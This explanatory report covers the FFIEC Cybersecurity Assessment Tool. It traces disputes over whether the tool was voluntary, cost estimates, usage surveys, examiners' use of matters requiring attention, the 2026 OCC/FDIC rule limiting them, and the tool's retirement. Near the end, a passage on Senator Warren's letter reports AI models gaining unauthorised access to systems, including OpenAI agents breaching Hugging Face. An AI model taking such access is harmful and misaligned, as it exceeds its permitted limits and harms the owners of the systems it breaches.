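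In the first round, several commenters predicted that banks would see the CAT as mandatory because examiners would use it. One asked the agencies to ensure that examiners did not force banks to use the tool or justify a different choice. In the December 2015 Federal Register notice, the agencies replied that examiners would not require a bank to complete the CAT, but might ask for a copy if it had. They were also adding statements that the CAT was voluntary to examiners' training materials. The OCC's *Supporting Statement*, filed with its request for approval, reports that a commenter in the second round feared examiners would press banks towards a particular risk or maturity level. The agencies repeated that they expected no particular level.

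By 2019 examiners had been using the CAT for more than three years. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council and one trade group told the agencies that most institutions did not perceive it as voluntary, a complaint that had earlier been only a prediction. Commenters also asked that examiners not make banks translate other frameworks into the CAT's format, arguing that an examiner who had to complete a CAT should do the translating. In the July 2019 Federal Register notice, the agencies agreed that examiners would not require banks to complete the CAT or translate another framework into it, and that banks could use the NIST CSF or any other method.

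This is better evidence of what bankers believed than of what examiners did. The agencies' summaries contain no case of a bank that faced consequences for refusing to complete the CAT. One trade group complained that examiners sometimes gave a completed assessment only a cursory look, or none, which does not fit with examiners insisting on it. But belief was probably enough to change behaviour, because a bank that thinks its examiner wants a CAT will complete one, and nobody will learn what would have happened if it had not.

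The commenters and the agencies also disagreed about the work involved, and the estimates varied enormously.

| Who made the estimate | Hours | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, July 2015 | 80 | Any institution, each year |
| Texas and Massachusetts, September 2015 | 50 to 60 | A multi-billion-dollar bank |
| Commenters, 2015 | 80 to 100 | A credit union |
| | Hundreds, up to 2,000 or more | Small to large institutions |
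| Federal agencies, December 2015 | 80 to 180 | By asset size, each year |
| A commenter, 2016 | 200 to 300 | An assessment still unfinished |
| A trade group, 2019 | 40 or less, then 15 to 20 | A community bank's first assessment, then each update |

The agencies valued an hour of this work at $101. The Texas bank would spend about $12,000 a year at the agencies' estimate of 120 hours, and about $30,000 at 300 hours. For all 16,821 institutions, the agencies estimated a total of 1.47 million hours, or $149 million. They assumed that every institution would complete the CAT, which they called conservative because completion was voluntary.

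The spread is partly due to the size of the bank and partly due to which tasks people counted. Several commenters included the time to collect evidence, brief committees and prepare for the examination. The agencies defended leaving out the last two, arguing that they were not part of completing the form and so were not a burden under the Act. They treated reporting to a board as a usual business practice, which the rules also exclude. They assumed that staff would already have the information needed as evidence, and wrote that there was "no expectation that financial institutions develop supporting documentation".

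That last assumption is reasonable if the form stays in the bank's own files, but less so if an examiner may read it. In 2019 several banks opposed automated collection of the results because they would then need more "defensible answers" during an examination. A bank that expects to defend its answers has to document them first. The dispute about hours was therefore largely another dispute about whether the assessment was voluntary. The agencies did not change their estimates by bank size again after December 2015.

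### How many banks used it

No agency published usage figures. The agencies declined to release results in 2015, 2019 and 2022, each time citing the tool's voluntary status. The available numbers come from private surveys. Bank Director asked about the CAT in its 2016 survey and again in its *2017 Risk Practices Survey* (2017). GRC World Forums' *Cybersecurity and compliance among bank directors' concerns in US* (2023) reports a later round. The other source is the software company Tandem, which published figures in a release (2020) and in *The State of Cybersecurity in the Financial Institution Industry* (2021).

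| Survey | When | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Director | January 2016 | 161 directors and executives of banks above $500 million | 62% had completed the CAT |
| Bank Director | December 2016 to January 2017 | 167, from the same group | 66% had completed the CAT, 12% a different assessment; 20% unsure |
| Tandem | 2020 report | 252, of whom 80% represented banks | 82% used the CAT as their main method |
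| Tandem | November 2020 to April 2021 | 237 | 89% used the CAT |
| GRC World Forums | January 2023 | Bank Director's annual risk survey | 89% had completed an assessment, and most banks used the CAT |

Tandem sold software for completing the CAT, so its customers are probably overrepresented in its samples. Bank Director's figures are less skewed in this way, but they leave out the smallest banks, and in 2017 a fifth of its respondents didn't know whether their bank had used the tool. Among those who knew, about four in five said it had. Only 1% said their bank had done no assessment and had no plan for one.

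High usage doesn't prove that banks were compelled to use the CAT, since it was free and small institutions had asked for something like it. In the 2017 survey, 30% of respondents at banks above $10 billion had used a different assessment, against 16% at banks below $1 billion. This is one hint that banks with more resources felt freer to choose, but the first group had only about ten people, and the figure was 4% among banks between $5 billion and $10 billion.

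### What examiners follow when there is no form

Examiners follow their own procedures whether or not a bank has completed a CAT. The oldest procedures the agencies share are the numbered steps in the FFIEC's technology handbook. In one step, which the FFIEC quoted when it matched the CAT to the handbook, examiners "determine the adequacy of board and management oversight" of electronic banking. The handbook's 2016 information security booklet lets institutions choose one or more recognised technology frameworks to refer to, as the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA) pointed out in its July 2022 letter on the CAT.

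The Information Technology Risk Examination programme, or InTREx, is the most important document for the hypothetical Texas bank. The FDIC developed it with the Federal Reserve and state supervisors, and introduced it in June 2016 in letter FIL-43-2016. Before the examination, the bank completes a questionnaire called the Information Technology Profile, and examiners use the answers to decide where to look. They then work through one module for each of the four URSIT components, so each module leads directly to a rating. Examiners also record conclusions on cybersecurity and on the interagency information security guidelines. The CAT is optional, but the bank cannot sensibly skip the questionnaire, and many of the controls that InTREx examiners look for are also in the CAT's baseline.

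The OCC moved away from the CAT more visibly. In June 2023 it published its Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program in Bulletin 2023-22, organised around the functions of the NIST CSF. Examiners use it alongside the agency's other procedures. The agency wrote that the programme created no new expectations and that banks did not have to use it to assess themselves. A framework can still enter an examination through such a programme without a self-assessment form, and a national bank that files its evidence under NIST's headings now has it in roughly the order in which the examiner will ask for it.

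The agencies have insisted that self-assessments and examinations are separate. In NCUA's *FFIEC Encourages Standardized Approach to Assessing Cybersecurity Preparedness*, an August 2019 statement, the FFIEC's members wrote that the CAT, the NIST CSF and similar tools "are not examination programs". The Federal Reserve made the same distinction in Community Banking Connections' *Cybersecurity Risks and Resources*. The distinction is a fair description of the FDIC after 2016, but it fits the OCC less well, since the OCC wrote in 2016 that it "has implemented the Assessment as part of the bank examination process".

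### Signs that a tool has crossed over

The request list is the best public sign that a voluntary tool has become a de facto requirement, because it shows what examiners ask for before anyone has found a problem. A recent example is the Ransomware Self-Assessment Tool, or R-SAT, which state supervisors developed to help institutions check their defences against attackers who lock up data and demand payment. They updated it in October 2023. Massachusetts required its institutions to submit the new version by 30 April 2024 and added a completed copy to the request list for technology examinations from 1 May, according to the accounting firm Wolf & Company's *MA-Chartered Financial Institutions*. Submission was therefore mandatory about six months after the update. The Texas Department of Banking's *Reference Material* (2026) still lists the department's 2020 notice on the tool among its examiners'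 technology references.

Examiner training is harder for outsiders to observe, and its meaning can be ambiguous. The agencies cited their training materials as proof that examiners knew the CAT was voluntary, but an agency has little reason to train examiners on a form they will never handle. Banks sometimes ask for examiner training themselves. In September 2022, the ABA Banking Journal reported, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked the FFIEC to keep the CAT voluntary and to train examiners on other frameworks, including the NIST CSF. The two groups also wanted agencies to base examinations on widely recognised standards, partly because more potential recruits would already know them. Large banks would benefit because using one framework for all their supervisors costs less than using several. But examiners who learn one framework well may be slower to accept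 a bank's own alternative.

The CAT also became harder to drop once directors expected to see its results, because a bank that abandoned it would have had to explain the change to its board as well as to its examiner. The FFIEC published an overview of the CAT for chief executives and boards, and the consultancy CoNetrix's *FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool Reader's Digest Version* identified board oversight as a major theme. In Bank Director's January 2016 survey, 18% of respondents said that their board had approved triggers for updating and reporting the assessment. A year later, 37% of respondents whose bank had completed an assessment said so.

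Vendors noticed the CAT early. An article in Utah Banker (2015) warned that examiners often used "items-not-mandated" anyway and urged banks to get familiar with the tool quickly. By September 2015, Texas regulators knew of private firms offering automated versions. In 2019, about a fifth of Texas banks contributed data to a benchmarking study on a commercial platform that automated the CAT, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Byting back* (2019). Vendors build products for any popular form, compulsory or not, so these products are weak evidence that the CAT was effectively required. They do make it more expensive to switch to another tool. In its 2022 letter, the ICBA wanted the CAT to stay voluntary but also to continue, because community banks had spent money on products built around it and a switch would be "burdensome and costly".

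The vendors had less to lose from a switch. Tandem's CAT software was its most popular compliance product, according to the company's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Assessment Software Supports Frameworks that Replace the FFIEC CAT*. After the FFIEC announced that it would retire the CAT, Tandem rebuilt the software to cover the NIST CSF, several other frameworks and the NCUA's examination programme.

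## What it costs a bank to depart from guidance

No federal law penalized a bank for declining to use the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT), so the risk was indirect. An examiner might find the bank's security weak, and that finding might lead to a lower rating, limits on expansion and, in rare cases, a public order. In 2026 the OCC and the FDIC made it harder for their examiners to make such findings, and the Federal Reserve did much the same through instructions to its staff.

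### From a comment to a penalty

Suppose the hypothetical Texas bank with $600 million in assets has ordinary defences but has never recorded how it chose them. Its supervisors could respond in several ways, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Step | What happens | Who learns of it | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | An examiner raises the gap with management | Management | Some staff time |
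| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | Examiners direct the board to correct it | The board | Repairs, consultants, follow-up reviews |
| Lower rating | Examiners mark down technology or management | The board | Higher insurance premiums, closer supervision |
| Limits on expansion | The agency delays or refuses an application | Often nobody outside | Lost mergers and branches |
| Formal order | The agency orders the bank to change | The public | Legal fees, worried customers and investors |
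| Civil money penalty | The agency fines the bank | The public | The fine |

Examiners were using MRAs long before banks had computers. In their 2026 rule, the OCC and the FDIC quote instructions from 1951 in which the OCC called the MRA page one of the most important in an examination report. One commenter asked the agencies to describe an MRA as a warning rather than a binding order. The agencies answered that a bank "must take corrective action", but also that failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. To punish a bank that ignores an MRA, an agency therefore needs some other ground, usually the underlying weakness.

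Even so, an MRA is expensive. The OCC cites consultants' rates of $150 to $300 an hour at lower-tier firms and $300 to $1,200 at the top ones. At the lower-tier rates, 200 hours of help would cost the Texas bank $30,000 to $60,000, before counting its own staff's time or any new equipment. At about $12,000 a year, the CAT would have paid for itself in consultants' fees alone if it cut the yearly chance of such a finding by 20 to 40 percentage points. The MRA might also stay open for a long time. The agencies acknowledged that examiners often kept MRAs open after a bank had finished its repairs, to see whether the repairs would last.

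A lower rating raises a bank's deposit insurance premiums by less than bankers' anxiety about it might suggest. Under the formula the FDIC adopted for small banks in 2016, the management rating makes up a quarter of a weighted CAMELS average. Each full point on that average adds about 1.5 hundredths of a percentage point to the annual premium rate, which applies to assets minus tangible equity. If the Texas bank has $60 million of equity, a downgrade from 2 to 3 in management alone would cost it about $20,000 a year.

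The effect on expansion can be much larger. The OCC's licensing rules reserve their fast track for banks with a composite rating of 1 or 2. A financial holding company, which may own securities and insurance businesses as well as banks, must keep each of its banks "well managed", and a management rating of 3 fails that test. The company then faces limits on new activities and acquisitions until the bank meets the standard again. A bank with no plans to grow can tolerate these restrictions, but one in the middle of a merger will probably accept almost any change an examiner suggests to its information security documentation.

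Agencies often try a private agreement before they issue a formal order. Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act requires more than poor judgement before an agency can impose a penalty for an unsafe or unsound practice. For the middle tier of penalties, up to $25,000 a day before adjustment for inflation, the bank must have acted recklessly. The practice must also have been part of a pattern, caused or been likely to cause more than a minimal loss, or brought the bank some gain. The highest tier requires knowing misconduct and a substantial loss or gain. Merely preferring a different security framework falls well short of the standard for either tier.

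### Using another framework and using none

A bank that used the NIST Cybersecurity Framework in place of the CAT could still show its examiner how it had identified threats, chosen controls and reported to its board. The examiner might need extra time to match the bank's headings to the examination procedures, work that the agencies had agreed not to require of banks. The bank's extra work was mostly explanation, which a large bank with its own security staff could handle easily.

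A bank with no framework could face a more serious problem, because the interagency information security guidelines require it to assess threats whether or not it uses a template. An examiner who found no such assessment could criticise the bank without mentioning the CAT. The bank might still feel pressure to adopt the CAT, since that was the easiest way to produce an assessment, while the agency could truthfully say it was enforcing an older duty.

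A bank can also meet the guidelines with a method it designed itself. It must then persuade an examiner who has probably never seen the method, and do so again when the examiner changes. This burden is real, but it arises because the method is unfamiliar, not because the bank declined to use a particular form. On the third of the five questions, then, dropping the CAT without a replacement had become difficult for a bank, while replacing it with NIST was only mildly difficult.

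### Two orders over data security

Two public orders from 2020 show what can lead to the outcomes in the last rows of the table. In August 2020, the OCC fined Capital One $80 million after a hacker obtained the personal data of about 100 million people in the United States. The OCC found that the bank had moved important systems to a public cloud without first setting up an effective process for assessing the risk, and had been slow to correct the weaknesses. It cited both unsafe or unsound practices and noncompliance with the interagency security guidelines.

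Two months later the OCC fined Morgan Stanley's banks $60 million over how they closed two data centres in 2016. The banks had not properly assessed the risk of using a vendor and its subcontractors to dispose of the equipment. They had also not kept an adequate inventory of the customer data on the devices. The OCC again cited the security guidelines.

The OCC acted against both banks for failing to assess and control risk, not for choosing the wrong template. Both banks were also very large. The orders are therefore weak evidence that a small bank would have been fined for refusing the CAT. But they probably made directors more afraid of the guidelines, by showing that a vague phrase such as "appropriate due diligence" could support an eight-figure penalty.

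The OCC might find it harder to bring the Capital One case in the same form today. The fine and the $190 million Capital One later agreed to pay to settle customers' claims total roughly 5% of its 2019 profit of about $5.5 billion. It is debatable whether that would count as material harm under the 2026 definition of an unsafe or unsound practice, although the OCC would apply a lower threshold to a bank of that size than to a small one. The OCC could still use section 39 of the Act to demand a plan for meeting the guidelines, and could seek a penalty if the bank broke a resulting order.

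### Why few banks contest a finding

In 1994, Congress required each federal banking agency to set up a process for appealing examiners' findings. The person who decides an appeal may not report to the person who made the finding, and the agency must have safeguards against retaliation by examiners. In *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015), law professor Julie Andersen Hill found that banks seldom used the process, which varied considerably between agencies.

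A low number of appeals may mean that most findings are right, or that banks think an appeal is not worth the risk. The public cannot easily tell which, because examination reports and ratings are confidential. A bank that thinks its examiner is insisting on the CAT therefore cannot publish the finding, and it has no good way to learn whether examiners treat its competitors the same way.

The bank will also face the same agency at its next examination and will need its consent for a merger or a new branch. Even if no examiner ever retaliates, a cautious board may prefer to spend $40,000 on a new risk assessment rather than take that chance. Complying with a single finding usually costs a modest amount, so a bank can comply with a long series of requests without any one of them seeming worth contesting.

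Courts offer little help to a bank that disputes a matter requiring attention (MRA). A bank that contests a cease-and-desist order is entitled to a hearing and then to review by a federal court of appeals, but the statute has no equivalent route for an MRA. Cease-and-desist orders are rare, so banks lack these rights against the ordinary findings that shape their behaviour.

Both agencies that wrote the 2026 rule have been changing their appeals processes. The FDIC issued new guidelines in January 2026, after proposing in July 2025 to have a separate office hear appeals instead of a committee of senior insiders. The OCC proposed an appeals board in February. The new rule may also help, because examiners must now tell a bank the basis for an MRA, using "objective facts and sound reasoning". The agencies expect this to help a bank decide whether to appeal. But they refused to set a burden of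 proof, so a bank must still argue against an examiner's judgement without knowing how much evidence is enough.

### Whether guidance binds

Bankers and their lawyers often describe this system as rulemaking without public comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally publish a proposal and consider public comments before it creates a binding rule. It can issue a general statement of policy without these steps because such a statement is not supposed to be binding. If examiners then treat the statement as a standard and banks cannot safely ignore it, the agency gets the effect of a rule without having to answer objections or defend the rule in court.

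Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, took much of this criticism seriously in a January 2020 speech, *Spontaneity and Order*. He accepted that supervision needs confidentiality and quick judgement, but worried that it gave banks too little notice of what the government expected. He proposed seeking public comment on significant guidance, sending it to Congress, and limiting MRAs to violations of law and material threats to safety and soundness. The banking agencies have since adopted versions of the limit on MRAs.

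The best-known test case concerned loans to companies that already had heavy debts. In 2013 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC wrote in guidance that debt above six times a borrower's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation "raises concerns" in most industries. Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress, whether the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. In October 2017 the GAO concluded that it was, so the agencies should have sent it to Congress, which could have voted to overturn it.

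The GAO classified the lending guidance as a general statement of policy, which the Congressional Review Act covers along with binding rules. The GAO did not find that banks had a legal duty to stay below six times earnings, though critics sometimes cite its opinion as proof that guidance is secretly binding.

There is better evidence on how banks responded. Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied the 2013 lending guidance in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (2017). They found that banks reduced this lending mainly after November 2014, when the agencies clarified their expectations in answers to common questions. The largest and most closely supervised banks cut back most, and nonbank lenders took over some of the business. Banks evidently did not treat the guidance as binding until they understood how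 supervisors meant to use it, and a similar delay would be plausible for a technology framework.

Defenders of supervision reply that critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of rulemaking. Daniel Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's work on bank regulation after the 2008 crisis, argues in *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law* (2022) that Congress deliberately gave the agencies broad powers to examine banks and correct unsafe conduct. Requiring rulemaking procedures for each supervisory judgement would undo that choice. A bank's condition can change in days, but a regulation takes a year or more to write.

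In *Why Supervise Banks?* (2021), the legal scholar Lev Menand argues that because bank deposits serve as money, a chartered bank exercises a privilege delegated by the government and should expect continuing oversight of how it does so. On this view, a supervisor who asks for a safer practice is more like a principal instructing an agent than a police officer enforcing a code. The historians Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta write in *Private Finance, Public Power* (2025) that American supervision has involved discretion and negotiation since the nineteenth century. In their account, this is how the country has long divided responsibility for financial risk between bankers and officials, though critics see it as a recent drift away from law.

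These arguments are stronger for some kinds of guidance than for others. An examiner who sees a bank losing deposits may have to act the same day, and publishing the finding could start the run the examiner is trying to prevent. Neither reason applies well to a standard questionnaire with 494 statements. The FFIEC could have sought public comment on the CAT's contents before releasing it without compromising confidentiality. The defenders' arguments apply better to the judgement that a particular bank's score is too low for its risks, which no general rule could settle in advance.

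*Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), by the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo, offers an explanation that does not depend on anyone trying to evade the law. Parrillo interviewed 135 people in agencies, companies and advocacy groups across several industries. Firms had strong reasons to follow guidance if they needed an agency's approval for their plans, or if the agency monitored them continuously and they wanted a reputation for good faith. Many also had compliance staff whose standing depended on taking guidance seriously. Banks meet all of these conditions.

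Parrillo found that officials also had ordinary reasons to be inflexible. If they let one firm depart from guidance, its competitors may complain of favouritism. Considering each alternative properly takes time, and an official who approves an unusual method may be blamed if it fails. An examiner who accepts a CAT without question but asks for three meetings about a bank's own assessment may just be short of time. Parrillo's findings suggest that telling banks a framework is voluntary will do little unless examiners have the time and training to evaluate alternatives.

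### The commitments of 2018 and 2021

The agencies first responded to the critics by changing what examiners may write. On 11 September 2018 the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC, the NCUA and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a joint statement on supervisory guidance. They promised not to base enforcement action on guidance or criticise institutions for "violating" it. They also planned to restrict their use of numerical thresholds in guidance, such as the six-times figure for loans, because readers tend to treat a number as a limit.

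The agencies' statement about guidance was itself guidance, so a later official could have ignored it. In November 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, and the American Bankers Association petitioned the agencies to put the statement's promises into regulations. The agencies did so in early 2021. The petitioners also asked that examiners issue matters requiring attention (MRAs) only for violations of a statute, regulation or order. The agencies refused because they considered it part of their job to raise unsafe practices before a bank broke any law.

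Frameworks kept considerable influence under the 2021 rules, because an examiner could still call a bank's risk assessment inadequate and point to guidance for a better one. The bank would then have to do much the same work as if the examiner had based the criticism directly on the guidance. The rules did strengthen a bank's position in a dispute, because the examiner had to identify a problem with the bank's own practice, but the problem did not have to be important.

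### The higher bar of 2025 and 2026

The OCC and the FDIC addressed importance directly in a rule. They proposed it in October 2025, received 36 comments and issued the final version on 27 August 2026, effective 2 November. The OCC bulletin announcing the rule to banks, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), describes its aim as putting material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Federal Reserve changed its approach through staff memos. *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) set out the first version on 29 October 2025, and *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced it the following April. A third version, with the same title as the second (Federal Reserve, 2026), followed on 24 September.

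| | OCC and FDIC | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Regulation | Memo to staff |
| MRA for a threat to safety and soundness | Material harm "could reasonably be expected" under current or foreseeable conditions, or has occurred | "Significant probability of significant harm" (April 2026 wording), or significant actual harm |
| Enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice | Material harm is "likely" or has occurred | "Abnormal probability of abnormal harm", or abnormal actual harm |

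The OCC and the FDIC apply the same test of prudent operation to MRAs as to unsafe or unsound practices, and in both cases a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund can substitute for harm to the bank. Orrick (2026) and PwC's *Fed supervisory principles, final small business data rule and more* (2026) both report the Federal Reserve's April wording for MRAs. The difference in form affects how long the changes last. The OCC and the FDIC would normally have to propose a new rule and take comments to reverse their changes, whereas the Federal Reserve's staff replaced their standard twice in eleven months.

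The OCC or the FDIC can issue an MRA for a weak control that has not yet caused a loss, but only when the examiner reasonably expects the weakness to cause material harm if it continues. Harm means losses or other damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. This list includes every CAMELS component except management, so poor governance alone does not count as harm.

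Three possible gaps at the Texas bank illustrate the difference. If its main banking system runs on software its manufacturer no longer supports, an examiner could probably issue an MRA, because the agencies use unsupported systems as their example of a serious weakness. If an old loan system overwrites its logs but another device records the same activity, the examiner must take that substitute into account and would struggle to show material harm. An MRA is very unlikely if the bank only lacks a written policy on sharing threat information, though that was enough to put it below baseline on the CAT.

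Examiners can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking law or regulation without showing financial harm to the bank. The agencies intend to do so only for substantive violations, including those that form a pattern, involve misconduct by insiders, or have a more than minimal effect on customers, financial or otherwise. A bank that repeatedly failed to report serious computer incidents within 36 hours, as a federal regulation has required since 2022, might receive an MRA even if it lost no money.

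Failing to follow interagency guidelines is not a violation of law and cannot support an MRA on that ground. Frameworks like the CAT drew most of their legal support from the interagency security guidelines, so examiners have lost the simplest way to turn a gap in a framework assessment into an MRA.

The agencies also set a higher threshold for material harm at small, simple banks, and look at each bank's finances as a whole instead of at single business lines. They expect this to protect community banks from excessive findings. The protection may be weaker than they expect in cybersecurity, because one attack can be large relative to a small bank's income. If the Texas bank earns 1% of its assets, or $6 million a year, a $2 million ransomware incident would equal a third of its annual profit, while the same loss would be trivial for Capital One.

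An examiner who sees a weakness below the MRA threshold may offer a "supervisory observation". The bank does not have to act on it, present it to the board or submit a plan. Examiners may not track whether the bank adopts the suggestion, or turn it into an MRA merely because the bank has declined it at several examinations. A bank may therefore keep declining a recommendation to use the NIST framework at examinations 18 months apart. One commenter wanted examiners to be able to issue an MRA after repeated refusals, but the agencies replied that the decision belongs to the bank unless circumstances change enough to meet the MRA standard.

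This protection has an important gap, because examiners may still use the facts behind an observation to support a rating. The agencies had suggested requiring an MRA or enforcement action alongside any downgrade to a composite of 3 or worse, which would have made it difficult to lower a rating over minor weaknesses. They set the idea aside as outside the scope of the rule while the FFIEC considers its revision of CAMELS. Until that revision is settled, a bank can avoid an MRA over a security weakness and still receive a lower management rating because of it. The pressure to adopt a framework could move from findings to ratings, where outsiders would be even less likely to notice it.

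The change could still be substantial in practice. The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs and estimates that this will probably save its banks more than $100 million a year. That averages about $100,000 for each of its 986 institutions, though large banks will presumably get most of the savings. The FDIC has stopped using its two older kinds of finding, matters requiring board attention and supervisory recommendations. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, it will review those still outstanding and either redesignate them as MRAs or close them. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) reports that the OCC has also revised its enforcement manual and published its MRA manual for the first time. Banks can therefore now read the instructions behind a finding.

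The Federal Reserve has given banks a new incentive to find their own problems. Under the April memo, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, a deficiency that would justify an MRA is presumptively treated as an observation if the bank identified it first and promptly began a reasonable repair. A bank that finds a serious gap through a framework assessment may therefore avoid an MRA, whereas under the older approach the assessment mainly gave its examiner a list of faults. This change could encourage voluntary self-assessment more effectively than examiners' reminders did.

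The rule does not cover state supervisors. Texas and Massachusetts can keep requiring cyber assessments under their own powers, so state examiners may now ask more of a state-chartered bank than federal examiners do.

### The October 2026 challenge

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked all three agencies on 23 October 2026 to withdraw these limits. Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats* that Warren cited recent attacks in which AI models gained unauthorised access to systems, including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. She argued that examiners need to make banks fix vulnerabilities before attackers use them. She had raised related concerns with the Treasury in June, as Anthropic prepared to release AI models able to exploit critical software flaws, according to the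 Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Secretary Bessent on Cybersecurity Resilience of Financial Sector* (2026).

Warren argues in her letter to the Federal Reserve that an examiner may not be able to show that a cybersecurity risk is "abnormal", because assessments combine many uncertain estimates and AI is changing the threats quickly. Her point is stronger if AI makes attacks more common at every bank, because a dangerous level of risk could then become normal, and an examiner might have less reason to call any one bank's exposure abnormal.

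In the letter to the OCC and the FDIC, Warren objected that examiners could act on a vulnerability only if serious financial harm was "likely", not merely possible or plausible. That fairly describes the test for enforcement action, but the MRA test is lower. The agencies also declined to define "likely" as a percentage, partly because they agreed that nobody can measure such probabilities precisely. As AI-assisted attacks become more common, examiners should find it easier to argue that an attack on an unpatched system is reasonably foreseeable. The rule could therefore allow more cybersecurity findings over time even if its text doesn't change.

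Some objections predate the concern about AI. In February 2026, Warren and four other Democratic senators asked the OCC and the FDIC to abandon the proposal, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Reed, Van Hollen, Whitehouse, Blumenthal Call On OCC and FDIC* (2026). They argued that a test of "material" harm, with no clear way to assess it, would stop examiners from correcting problems early. Several commenters on the proposal agreed. Some described weak policies and procedures as early signs of financial trouble, and others warned that the rule would neglect improbable but very damaging events, a description that fits a major cyberattack.

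The agencies answered that their experience did not support treating paperwork as a leading indicator, and that examiners with fewer minor findings to pursue would concentrate on the risks that cause banks to fail. They argued that an examiner in 2022 could have foreseen a large rise in interest rates and issued an MRA under the new standard to Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 after rates rose. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure offers some support for both sides. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, so examiners had been able to criticise it, but they had not forced it to correct its most dangerous weaknesses in time.

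The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, supports the rule and makes a similar case about priorities. It expects the rule to reduce examiner overreach and the burden of findings that it calls "nonbinding but influential", but warns that the shift may remain largely theoretical without internal controls and a change of culture among supervisors.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has tried to separate cybersecurity from the paperwork that the reforms target. She named cybersecurity as a material non-financial risk on which banks should stay focused, according to Patomak's *Vice Chair Bowman Elaborates on Supervisory Priorities and Examination Approach*. In September 2026 she called for boards and managers to work actively to prevent cyber incidents, with oversight tailored to a bank's size and complexity (Campbell 2026, *Bowman*).

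When Bracken's article appeared on 26 October, the Federal Reserve had confirmed only that it received Warren's letter, and the other two agencies had not responded to a request for comment. The OCC had already conceded part of Warren's argument. In its analysis of the rule, it wrote that a narrower MRA standard could delay the discovery of risks and lead to higher losses or, in extreme cases, a bank's failure. It judged this unlikely, but added that the net effect would depend on its own policies and oversight and on how bank managers responded.

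## Why the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool was retired and what replaced it

On 29 August 2024, the FFIEC announced that it would withdraw the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT) on 31 August 2025. It named several frameworks that banks could use instead but endorsed none of them. Supervisors still expected banks to assess their cyber risk.

### The reasons on record

In its statement, the FFIEC described the CAT's fundamental controls as sound. Its only stated reason for retiring the tool was that newer government and industry resources had become available. It decided not to update the CAT to reflect two of them, version 2.0 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (NIST CSF) and the Cybersecurity Performance Goals from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It did not explain why it preferred retirement to an update. The notices sent to banks, including the OCC's *FFIEC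 Cybersecurity Assessment Tool Sunset Statement* (2024) and the FDIC's *Sunset of FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool* (2024), repeat the same reason in nearly the same words.

State supervisors were blunter about the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT). The Texas Department of Banking told its banks that "weaknesses in the CAT have emerged with the passage of time". Three weeks later, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) said the CAT on its own was "an inadequate assessment tool", but neither organization listed the weaknesses.

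Most of the alternatives to the CAT were not new, so their arrival can't fully explain its retirement. The FFIEC's members had already listed the NIST CSF and two industry frameworks alongside the CAT as acceptable choices in an August 2019 statement. NIST and one of the industry groups did issue major new versions in February 2024, six months before the FFIEC announced the retirement. The FFIEC had matched the CAT to NIST's older version, so keeping it current would have meant redoing that work and probably writing new statements for the CAT.

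Several other reasons are plausible, though the agencies' notices do not mention all of them.

| Possible reason | Is it documented? | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Newer resources were available | Yes, by the FFIEC | New versions of other frameworks in February 2024 |
| The content was out of date | Yes, by state supervisors | A single revision, in 2017 |
| The CAT duplicated other frameworks | Partly; the FFIEC told banks to refer "directly" to NIST and CISA | Complaints from commenters since 2015 |
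| Agreement among the agencies took too much effort | No | Six voting members shared responsibility for the text |
| Banks filled it in mechanically | No | Yes-or-no answers and an all-or-nothing score |

The best evidence concerns the ageing of the CAT. In July 2022 the Independent Community Bankers of America asked the agencies to set up a working group of officials and bankers to review the tool regularly. The agencies replied in the Federal Register a month later that they were "continually seeking ways to update and improve" their tools, and gave as their example an extra answer option they had added five years earlier. The CAT's 494 fixed statements needed regular maintenance, and nobody seems to have been doing it.

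The difficulty of reaching agreement is harder to judge. The NCUA, acting alone, matched its own version of the CAT to NIST CSF 2.0 within weeks of the retirement, so a light update was clearly feasible. Rewriting the statements themselves would have been a much bigger job, which the NCUA did not attempt either.

The withdrawal also coincided with a paperwork deadline, though this could easily be chance. The agencies needed approval from the Office of Management and Budget to keep offering the CAT, and in 2016 the OCC described three years as the standard term. OMB.report, a website that tracks these approvals, lists renewals in July 2016, July 2019 and August 2022, so the next would have been due around August 2025. To renew it, the agencies would have had to defend the estimates of hours to the public again.

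The OCC also had less use for the tool by then. Fourteen months before the FFIEC's announcement, it had introduced NIST-based procedures for examiners in a bulletin, *Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program* (2023). The agency wrote that it needed to update its approach because attacks were evolving and banks were adopting a variety of frameworks. Its examiners no longer completed a CAT for each bank, so they had little reason to want the bank's own copy.

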